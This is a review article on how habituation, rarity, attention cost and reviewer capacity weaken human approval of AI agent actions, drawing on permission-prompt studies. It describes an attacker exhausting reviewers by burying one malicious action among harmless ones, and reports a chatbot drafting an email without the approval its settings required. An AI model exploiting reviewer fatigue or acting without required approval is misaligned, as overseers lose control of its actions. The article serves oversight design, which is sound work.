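# Habituation and Approval Fatigue: What Software Permission Prompts Teach About Approving AI Agent Actions

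## What permission prompts are and how AI agents use them

A permission prompt is a dialog that stops a program until the user allows or refuses a specific access or action. A phone shows one when an app first needs the camera, and a browser shows one when a website asks to send notifications. AI agents write code, send email and operate browsers on a person's behalf, and their software can now use the same kind of prompt, waiting for someone to agree before the agent runs a command or changes a file.

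That pause protects the user only if the user thinks about the request. Researchers have studied for decades how people respond to repeated interruptions of this kind, mostly in browsers and on phones. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Approval fatigue is a broader term for people taking less care over approval requests as the number of requests grows. Habituation can cause it, but so can haste or a considered judgment that the requests are nearly always harmless.

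### Warnings, permission prompts and consent dialogs

A warning tells the user about a danger and advises against continuing. The standard example is the full-page browser message about a website's invalid security certificate, which has a prominent button for going back and a fainter link for continuing. A permission prompt such as "Allow this app to use your location?" does not recommend an answer, because some apps, such as maps, need the location and others, such as flashlights, do not. A consent dialog asks the user to agree to terms or to a continuing practice, often because a law requires that agreement. A cookie banner, for example, asks visitors to agree to what a company will do with their data over months, rather than to a single action.

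The difference between warnings and permission prompts affects how to read the evidence, because someone who clicks past a warning has gone against advice, while someone who allows a request has answered a question, perhaps correctly. An agent's approval prompt is a permission prompt in form, but some products add a note on why the action is risky, which makes the prompt more like a warning.

Permission prompts also differ in timing. Android phones at first used install-time permissions, where the user saw a list when installing an app and had to accept all of it or give up the app. Since 2015 Android has used runtime permissions for sensitive data, which the user is asked to grant when the app first needs access. Runtime prompts give the user more context but cause more interruptions. Agents can interrupt far more often than apps do, because an agent may need approval for every command,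 while a camera app needs approval to use the camera only once.

### One coding task, prompt by prompt

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model with other software to call and run external tools. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The *tool calls* page of the Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to coding agents, gives reading a file and running a command as examples. The model requests the call, and the surrounding software carries it out. With per-action approval, a person allows or refuses each call before the software runs it.

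Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a failing test. The session is in Manual mode, which requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The agent first lists a folder and reads some files. No prompt appears, because file reads and searches need no approval, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

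The model then tries to run the tests, and work stops for a permission prompt. In Anthropic's documentation, the prompt has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", and the literal command, `npm test`. Below that are the question "Do you want to proceed?" and four answers. Three of them let the programmer approve the command, either just this once, with "don't ask again" for anything that fits `npm test *`, or while moving the whole session into auto mode. The fourth refuses it.

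Suppose the programmer picks the plain yes. The test fails as expected, and the model proposes a change to a source file, which raises a second prompt. Looking up a page of documentation on the web, running the test again, and committing the finished change to the project's history each raise another, for a total of five prompts for a small repair. If the programmer had chosen "don't ask again" at the first prompt, the second test run would have gone ahead without one.

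The usual answers differ mainly in how much future they cover:

| Answer | What it covers | How it works in Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow once | This action only | "Yes", with an optional comment to the model |
| Allow for the session | Similar actions until the session ends | Available for file edits |
| Always allow | A class of actions, in later sessions too | A saved rule such as `npm test *`, valid across the project |
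| Refuse | This action only | "No"; with a comment the agent continues, without one it normally stops |
| Switch prompts off | Nearly everything that follows | Auto mode (a second model reviews actions) or bypass mode (no review) |

Other products offer different sets of answers. The Agent Client Protocol has four standard ones, including "reject always", so a user can make a refusal last as long as an approval.

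"Always allow" turns an answer about one request into a standing rule that covers a whole class of future actions. The asterisk in `npm test *` stands for any further text. That rule is fairly narrow, but others are much broader. Anthropic cautions that a rule for `devbox run *`, which lets a helper program run whatever follows, also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current folder. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, but a user who sees the pattern may not work out how much it covers.

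New Claude Code users also no longer get prompt-by-prompt review by default. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions and VS Code editor sessions in recent versions start in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, judges each proposed action. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or appear to follow hostile instructions in something the agent has read. Users can still choose Manual mode or write rules that force a prompt for particular actions. The documentation still listed auto mode as a research preview in May 2026, so usage figures from before then mostly describe people who saw prompts unless they had taken steps to avoid them.

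### What the Model Context Protocol specification asks for

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and software. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released the current version of the standard, dated July 28, 2026. The specification's wording plainly affects a great many products, although download counts don't show how many people use them.

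Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. It states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls, and that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. Applications SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before making the call, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. In internet standards, "SHOULD" means that an implementer may depart from the recommendation for good reason, whereas "MUST" marks a requirement. The document also lets each application choose the form of the interaction.

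A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification's overview page uses more direct wording: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A host is the application the person uses. However, the specification makes "must" binding only when it is written in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The draft also states that the protocol cannot enforce this principle.

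The Model Context Protocol specification also leaves open how often an application should ask for confirmation, which is the central design choice for anyone worried about approval fatigue. One passage recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" in general, and another recommends them for "sensitive operations". Developers can therefore cite the specification to support prompting before every call or only before actions such as sending an email.

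One firm requirement affects what the user reads. Applications must treat a tool's annotations, which are its provider's descriptions of how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A prompt that repeats an untrusted annotation may show the user a description of the action written by an attacker.

### How common approval prompts are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) has the broadest count, covering 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen (71%) had some form of runtime approval. Sixteen let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, such as permitted folders or networks, and 14 let people write rules for its behavior. Most combined several of these.

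The count rests on public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, and one researcher did most of the coding, with spot checks by a colleague. More importantly, it records only whether a product has an approval mechanism. A system that stops at every command counts the same as one that stops only when the agent tries to leave its sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach). The figure of 15 out of 21 is therefore good evidence that approval prompts are a normal feature, but it doesn't show how many prompts a typical user sees. Wang and colleagues suggest that a request like "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens in Claude Code, but they offer this as an illustration, not a measurement.

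Their survey has more detail on what the prompts look like. Most products ask about single commands or calls, and the most common set of answers is allow or deny, plus an option to remember the choice. The prompts vary widely in how much information they show. By default, the general-purpose agent Manus gives almost no context, so the user is close to guessing. Claude Code shows the raw command, which helps programmers but few other users. The most detailed prompts are those for file edits, which compare old and new code line by line, and those for plan reviews, which summarize the whole plan. Command prompts, which make up most of daily use, show the least information.

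Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as a sign that the industry had settled on human judgment. Auto mode now does roughly what they found no product doing, by default in Claude Code.

Michael and Roesner compared research proposals with products and found that they take different approaches. They reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions (these are separate from the 21 products in the other survey). Only three rely on asking the user case by case. Twelve try to spare users the work of specifying permissions, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting permissions from the task. But only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

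They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four of the five asked the user case by case at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

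In the most troubling result, the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's log listed the call as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft is a minor matter, and a handful of simple tasks on two companies' products cannot show how common such behavior is. Still, a user who sees no prompt cannot safely conclude that the agent took no action that required approval.

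### Measuring how people answer

Studies of warnings usually report a click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismiss in order to continue. The remaining share is called adherence, so a 30% click-through rate means 70% adherence. Studies of permission prompts report a grant rate, the share of requests that users allow. This rate can shift without any change in how carefully people decide, depending on whether researchers count prompts that users close or ignore. It can also shift because a single "always allow" counts as one grant, though it may cover hundreds of later actions without another prompt.

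The catch rate is the share of dangerous or unwanted requests that a reviewer refuses. Computing it requires knowing which requests were dangerous or unwanted. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous or unwanted.

The grant rate is the share of all requests that a reviewer approves, and the catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. Two reviewers can have the same grant rate and very different catch rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. One reviewer refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have a grant rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests, so a high grant rate alone does not show carelessness.

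The two measures do constrain each other once the base rate is known. Write *g* for the grant rate, *c* for the catch rate and *b* for the base rate. Refusals make up 1 − *g* of all requests, and the dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses make up *b* × *c*. Those are a part of all refusals, so *b* × *c* cannot exceed 1 − *g*, which gives

*c* ≤ (1 − *g*) / *b*.

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who grants 99.5% of all requests can catch at most half of the dangerous ones. If only 0.1% are dangerous, a reviewer with the same grant rate could catch them all.

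In ordinary use, the base rate of dangerous requests is usually unknown because nobody has labeled them. Company logs can therefore provide plenty of data on how often people grant requests, but seldom on how often they catch dangerous ones. Experimenters get around this by planting dangerous requests themselves. They generally plant far more than people would meet in daily work, because otherwise each participant would see almost none.

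## Why people stop reading repeated prompts: the theories

Someone might approve a dangerous request after dozens of harmless ones for at least four reasons. They may have habituated to the prompt and barely seen it. They may have looked at it but expected nothing to be wrong, because nothing ever had been. They may have decided that reading it wasn't worth the time. Or they may have had no capacity left to review anything properly. A log records the same "yes" in every case, so we can distinguish these explanations only when something changes, such as the look of the prompt, the share of requests that are dangerous, the stakes or the number of requests.

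### Habituation

Psychologists have run experiments on habituation since the early twentieth century, and they agree much more about how it behaves than about why it happens. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) reviews ten properties that researchers accept. The response weakens with repetition, often exponentially, with the largest losses in the first few repetitions, and then levels off. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly recovers. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, it weakens faster or further than before, and some effects last for days or weeks. More frequent repetition also speeds up the decline.

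If habituation affects someone approving an agent's commands, they would read the first few prompts of the day with some care, quickly lose most of that care, and start each new morning with a little less of it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports eye-tracking measurements that fit this pattern, taken from people who viewed security warnings over five days.

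*Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists two more properties of habituation, both about what happens when the stimulus changes. Habituation generalizes to other stimuli that share features with the original. A novel stimulus can also restore the response to the old one, an effect called dishabituation, although the novel stimulus stops having this effect if it repeats too. Generalization is the more worrying property for agent prompts. The prompts for running a test and deleting a folder usually have the same layout and buttons, so a user could learn to ignore the dangerous prompt before ever seeing it.

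One theory explains why habituation has both a short-lived and a lasting part. In the model that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulate, a stimulus activates some of the elements that represent it in memory. Those elements then enter a refractory state, in which the stimulus cannot activate them again until they return to rest. In one simulation, the stimulus activates 80% of the resting elements, and at each later moment 10% of the active elements become refractory and 2% of the refractory ones return to rest. A second presentation 32 moments after the first produces only about half the response. A long enough pause completely undoes this short-lived reduction. But the person also learns to associate the stimulus with its surroundings, and this association lasts overnight, so the surroundings alone can put some elements into the refractory state before the stimulus arrives.

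If this is right, habituation should depend partly on place. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it sometimes does. A programmer who has stopped noticing approval prompts in a terminal window might therefore notice the same prompt on a phone, at least at first.

People often confuse habituation with habit, but Vance and colleagues distinguish the two. A habit is a learned sequence of acts that a cue triggers automatically, such as pressing Enter as soon as a box appears. People form habits because the acts get them what they want. Habituation happens earlier, at the stage of attention. It is involuntary, happens without awareness and requires no action. A user could have either one without the other. Moving the "yes" button would disrupt the habit of pressing it, but a habituated user might still miss the text above it.

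Tiredness makes a person respond less to everything, while a person who has habituated still responds to something that looks different. One way to distinguish them is to show the reviewer a request in an unfamiliar format late in a long session. If attention returns, the problem was habituation. If it doesn't, tiredness is the better guess.

If habituation were the only cause, how carefully users considered a prompt would depend on how often and how recently they had seen similar ones. The content of the request would hardly matter, because users who don't take in the text can't react to what it describes. Asking users whether they had become habituated wouldn't help much either, since they may not know.

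### The effect of rarity

A reviewer could give every prompt full attention and still miss dangerous requests because so few requests are dangerous. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates two factors that affect the miss rate. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before calling a request dangerous.

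Suppose each request gives the reviewer a feeling of suspicion that can be written as a number. Harmless requests average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses everything above some threshold. Write *b* for the base rate, and *k* for how many times worse it is to approve a dangerous request than to refuse a harmless one. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

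threshold = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *b*) / (*b* × *k*)].

If half of all requests are dangerous, and approving a dangerous request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer misses 16% of the dangerous requests. If only 1% are dangerous, the threshold rises to 3.3, and the reviewer misses 90% of them and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000. The reviewer is just as able to tell the two kinds apart and tries just as hard, but when danger is rare, minimizing the number of errors means missing most of the dangerous requests. If 1% are still dangerous but approving one is 99 times worse than refusing a harmless request, the best threshold goes back to 1.

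People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also show the effect, so training doesn't remove it.

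Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a standardized difference of 1.8, which is very large for psychology), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, so the true effect could be smaller than 1.8. I would still take the direction as settled, because the range Caruso and colleagues expect for future studies lies entirely on the same side of zero.

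Most of these experiments put the target in 2% to 5% of trials, and dangerous agent actions may well be rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study with much rarer targets, in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

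This effect may not carry over to approval prompts, for two reasons. First, Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they had been right, and people who approve agent actions seldom get such immediate correction. Second, the effect reverses in some sorting tasks without feedback, where people stretch a category to include more cases as it becomes rare. Judging a command is arguably closer to sorting than to searching a picture, so some reviewers might start refusing harmless requests. However, a user whose project keeps working after every approval may treat that as feedback.

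Rarity may also work through boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses of the 60 participants who remained after data cleaning, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. If that holds more widely, a reviewer's attention matters more than their standard of evidence. The task was very dull, though, and reading varied commands might hold attention better.

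Remedies have had modest success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing up searchers and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered the threshold. Rewards help too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a target's frequency had more influence than its reward. Telling reviewers that the stakes are high may therefore help less than the formula suggests.

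If the rarity of dangerous requests were the only cause, redesigning the prompt would have no effect. Users would catch a larger share of dangerous requests when those requests made up more of the total, even if the number of prompts stayed the same.

### Attention as a cost

From an economic perspective, users who ignore prompts may not be making a mistake. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks would do them. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes each user more than a second a day wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

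Herley's most striking example was the browser's certificate warning. Phishing sites at the time hardly ever used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warning, while legitimate sites with expired or misconfigured certificates did. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved anyone from harm. That claim was about the web of 2009, when most pages were unencrypted, and doesn't carry over to agents. The more general point still applies, that designers think about the worst case while users respond to the average one, and the two differ greatly when harm is rare.

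The same arithmetic works for approval prompts. Suppose one request in 5,000 is dangerous and careful reading takes 10 seconds. A user then spends 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, reading for each dangerous request that comes up. If careful reading catches 60% of them, each catch costs about 23 hours. In general, with reading time *t*, base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and average harm *H* measured in hours of work, reading pays only if

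*H* > *t* / (*b* × *c*).

In this example, careful reading is worth the time only if the average dangerous request would do more than 23 hours' worth of damage. A deleted folder that the user can restore from a backup in ten minutes falls far short of that, while a leaked customer database far exceeds it. Careful reading is harder to justify if a glance already catches some dangerous requests. If a two-second glance catches 20%, the remaining eight seconds catch only another 40 percentage points, which works out to about 28 hours of reading per additional catch.

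Users don't have the numbers they need for this calculation. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, a user who has answered 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of never having seen a dangerous one. That user could reasonably conclude that the prompts are pointless, but would be wrong if the rare dangerous action is catastrophic. The person reading the prompt also may not bear the loss. Herley pointed out that banks absorbed most losses from online fraud, which gave customers little reason to take precautions. A programmer who approves a command on an employer's system is in a similar position, so skipping the prompt can be rational for the programmer even if the company loses more than the programmer gains.

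*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) adds that people's willingness to comply runs out. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves against those to the organization, and the paper compares their limited willingness to a financial budget that managers should spend with care. Unrelated demands would then draw on the same budget, so an employee who had dealt with password changes and access forms all morning would have less patience for an agent's prompts in the afternoon. The 17 interviews suggest that such a budget exists, but they don't measure its size.

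If attention is limited, each prompt leaves less of it for the prompts that follow. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme and Grossklags (2011) describe each false alarm or needless question as taking attention from everyone else who needs it. A developer who adds a prompt gets whatever protection it offers, but the lost attention mostly weakens other developers' prompts, so developers as a group ask too much. Herley compares this to villagers overgrazing a common pasture. Böhme and Grossklags discuss taxing the use of attention as one remedy.

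Rational neglect differs from habituation in that the user can choose to start reading again. A user who skips prompts because they don't seem worth the effort would read the next one if told that the command would touch live customer data. A habituated user might not notice that warning.

### Reviewer capacity

The economic account concerns what people are willing to do. A reviewer may also become unable to do it, however much is at stake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI agents. Software gives each proposed action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests have come before:

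*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)), with *r*_min = 0.2.

Here *l* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 per request, reaching 0.5 at the 50th request and its floor of 0.2 at the 65th, where the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

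Asking about every action can then be worse than asking about some, because harmless requests make the reviewer less reliable by the time a dangerous one arrives. Suppose there are 100 actions, and the dangerous ones are equally likely to come at any point. If the software asks about all 100, the reviewer's reliability averages about 56%, so they catch about 56% of the dangerous actions. If it asks only about the 40 riskiest-looking actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, reliability averages 94%. The reviewer then catches about 85% of all dangerous actions, even though 10% of them run without review.

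The gain depends on how well the software chooses which actions to ask about. If it picked the 40 at random, they would include only 40% of the dangerous actions, and the catch rate would fall to 38%, well below the rate from asking every time. In this example, asking less is safer only if the 40 include at least 59% of the dangerous actions.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. Turan labeled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, where dangerous actions are much rarer.

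An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack starts to work only after the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

All of this rests on a curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. Turan acknowledges this, and also that the advantage of asking less follows directly from the assumption. The work doesn't show whether real reviewers start to slip after 25 requests or 250, or whether they slip gradually or all at once. The formula also starts with a perfect reviewer and has no term for rest. Its value is in showing what to measure: how reviewers' reliability changes with the number of requests, and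 how well the software can pick out the risky ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

These causes can act together, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, planting fake dangerous requests would counter the effect of real ones being rare, but it would also add to the reviewer's workload and take more time.

Removing harmless requests should help under all four explanations, as long as the dangerous ones stay in. The user sees fewer repetitions, a larger share of the remaining requests is dangerous, catching each dangerous request takes less reading, and the load is lighter. If a filter removed 90% of the harmless requests in the reading example and kept every dangerous one, the reading time per dangerous request caught would fall from 23 hours to about 2.3. Because all four explanations predict an improvement, an experiment in which fewer prompts lead to better decisions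 can't show which one is correct. Testing them requires changing one thing at a time, and the predictions below indicate what to change.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Remedy if it were the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Attention drops fastest over the first few prompts, and partly returns after a break or when the prompt looks different | Vary the prompt's appearance, space prompts out, and make risky requests look unlike routine ones |
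| Rarity | The catch rate rises with the share of requests that are dangerous, even if the number and look of the prompts stay the same | Filter out harmless requests, or plant test requests and give feedback |
| Cost of attention | People read more when reading is quick or when they would bear a large loss themselves | Shorten the prompts, limit who can interrupt, and make the reader share in the cost of mistakes |
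| Reviewer capacity | Care holds steady up to some number of requests and then falls, even for unfamiliar or high-stakes ones | Cap the number of requests per reviewer and save them for the riskiest actions |

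## Experiments on repeated warnings

Researchers can easily show that people ignore familiar warnings, but showing that familiarity is the reason is harder, and many early studies simply inferred it. According to a review by Vance and colleagues, 81% of participants in a 2012 laboratory study by Krol, Moroz and Sasse ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people later said they did so because they saw warnings every day. But people are poor judges of their own habituation. Experiments in which researchers control how often people see a message, or what it looks like, provide better evidence.

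### Attention over a working week

Vance and colleagues took their five days of eye-tracking measurements inside a brain scanner. Fifteen people aged 19 to 29 each came in at the same time every day and looked at 260 images for three seconds per image. Of these, 160 were security warnings and the rest showed ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed. A polymorphic warning might gain a symbol or a red background, or jiggle or grow as it appeared. Each warning appeared four times a day. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to rate the severity of each image's content.

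Eye fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, fell from an average of 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. More than half of that drop came by the second day. In the researchers' statistical model, participants lost about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition within a day, or 0.76 between the first viewing and the fourth. Overnight, they regained 0.37 on average, so about half of each day's loss carried over into the next. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition and partly recovered between days, although by the fifth day the recovery was no longer significant.

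The same group had already run a shorter version. The abstract of the resulting paper, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), reports a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, the first report on the five-day data, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues describe the same early drop and conclude that people habituate because of an automatic response in the brain, not willful carelessness.

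That conclusion goes a little further than the scans support. Neuroscientists still disagree about why the brain responds less to a repeated image. Some think the neurons involved need time to recover, others think the brain has learned what to expect, and recent work suggests both are true. We therefore can't tell from a weaker response in the scanner whether it reflects pure habituation or a learned expectation that nothing is wrong. "Dramatic" is also a strong word for the eye-tracking results. On the fifth day, people still looked at the image for an average of 2.1 of the three seconds, down from 2.3, though they had nothing else to look at.

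The changing warnings held attention better in the five-day study, but the advantage was modest. By the model's estimates, fixations on them declined about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly over the whole week, than fixations on unchanging warnings. Changing the appearance did not help attention recover overnight. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues had already found that changing warnings held attention better in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using both brain imaging and mouse tracking.

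### Three weeks of app permissions

People who pay less attention to a warning might still act on it, because they recognize it at a glance. To measure what people do, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told the university students taking part that it had nothing to do with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

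Some lists included one of four forbidden permissions: to charge purchases to the user's credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time, or sell web-browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these four. Written instructions told them not to download any app that asked for one, and warned that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. The lists were permission prompts, but the instructions made them work much like warnings. Because the instructions also made rejecting the app the right answer to every risky request, the adherence the researchers measured is a catch rate.

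The analysis covers 102 students who took part on at least half of the days. They saw 7,248 prompts, nearly five each per day, and 2,695 of those (37%) included a forbidden permission. Students whose prompts always looked the same caught 87% of the forbidden permissions at the start but only 55% after three weeks. When the prompts changed appearance every time, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

In the model, the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden permission halved about every 26 prompts when the prompt stayed the same and about every 58 when it changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, though this estimate is imprecise. The increase is consistent with the partial recovery seen in the scanner.

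Vance and colleagues assigned the students to the two kinds of prompt at random, so appearance probably caused the 21-point gap at the end. The evidence that repetition caused the overall decline is weaker, because no comparison group saw only a few prompts over the same three weeks. The students may have grown bored with the daily task or, as the researchers suggest, noticed that the forbidden apps never did any harm. Both groups had the same task and the same lack of consequences, so neither explanation is likely to account for the gap between them. Changing the prompt's appearance prevented 21 points of the 32-point decline seen with the unchanging prompt, and repetition, boredom or the lack of harm could account for the other 11. Even the 21 points may not all come from reduced habituation, since a prompt that flips or flashes could also remind people of their instructions.

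The researchers analyzed only the forbidden requests, so their results don't show whether students became worse at telling forbidden requests from allowed ones or just more willing to accept everything. More than a third of the prompts called for a refusal, which gave the students far more practice at refusing than most people get. If people are more likely to miss forbidden requests when they are rare, as happens with targets in visual search, the same students might have done worse with a realistic proportion of forbidden requests.

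### Dialogs that make people read the key text

Another approach is to block the "yes" button until the user has dealt with the important part of the dialog. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several such designs online. In the first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing games saw what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install a Microsoft browser plug-in. For some of them, the publisher's name was spelled "Miicr0s0ft".

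With a plain dialog, 61% of people installed the software when the publisher's name was misspelled and 63% when it was correct, so the misspelling made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name first, 32% installed the software when the name was misspelled and 60% when it was correct.

Retyping the publisher's name made more people read it, but some who read it still installed the suspicious software, which the researchers counted as the wrong choice. The researchers asked participants afterwards to pick out the publisher's name. With the plain dialog, 51% had installed the software and could not identify the publisher, and another 10% had installed it although they could. With retyping, the first figure fell to 8% and the second rose to 24%. In pilot tests, people who went ahead after spotting the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus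 software.

None of those people had seen the new designs before, so Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a separate experiment on repetition, which 872 people finished. Participants had five minutes to answer as many copies of one dialog as they could. At first only "yes" worked, and a line of text showed the number of dialogs so far. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The researchers recorded how many people pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared.

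| Dialog | What the user had to do before "yes" worked | Followed the new instruction at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Nothing | 14% |
| Key text in yellow on black | Nothing | 15% |
| Moving highlight, then a swipe | Watch the highlight, then move the mouse across the text | 43% |
| Moving highlight, then text that reappears letter by letter | Wait | 56% |
| Swipe | Move the mouse across the text | 58% |
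| Moving highlight and delay | Wait | 59% |
| Retype | Type out the text | 73% |

The yellow-on-black text, which follows the standard advice for road signs and poison labels, did surprisingly well in the first experiment, where people saw it once. After many repetitions it was hardly better than no emphasis at all. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested a shorter run of the plain dialog, and 13% of people noticed the instruction after 22 repetitions. About the same share noticed it after the full two and a half minutes, when people had seen many more, so nearly all of the decline happened within the first 22.

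This experiment had no condition with few repetitions, so it compared designs without measuring how much repetition had weakened each one. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues measured this a year later in *Harder to Ignore?* by randomly varying the number of repetitions. Some people saw the dialog once before the change, and others saw it 3 times, 20 times or for 150 seconds. With no attention-forcing feature, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. Repetition also made some of the designs that imposed a delay less effective, but not the two that made people interact with the text by swiping across it or retyping it.

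This is the cleanest evidence in the group that repetition causes people to miss things, since the number of dialogs each person saw was random and the task took only minutes. It is also the most artificial, because people were racing through meaningless boxes and did not have to judge risk to notice an instruction to press "no". Some may have missed the instruction for other reasons. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the 2014 study with the original software and found that a nonworking close button had confused participants, who kept trying to use it.

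### Dulled by other people's dialogs

Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to Accept?* (2010), a field experiment with users of an online anonymity tool, gave an early hint that habituation generalizes to similar-looking messages. According to Busse and colleagues, users agreed to a consent dialog more often when it looked like a typical software license agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that people's automatic acceptance of license terms carries over to questions about safety and privacy. But they could not control how many license agreements each user had clicked through before, so the experiment shows that a familiar style affects consent, not that past repetition causes the effect.

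*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) controlled how many notifications people saw before a security message. In the online experiment, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notification showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. At one point a security message appeared instead, apparently triggered by the website the picture came from. Half of the participants got this message after the first picture, before seeing any notifications, and the other half got it after the fifteenth, after dismissing 14 notifications.

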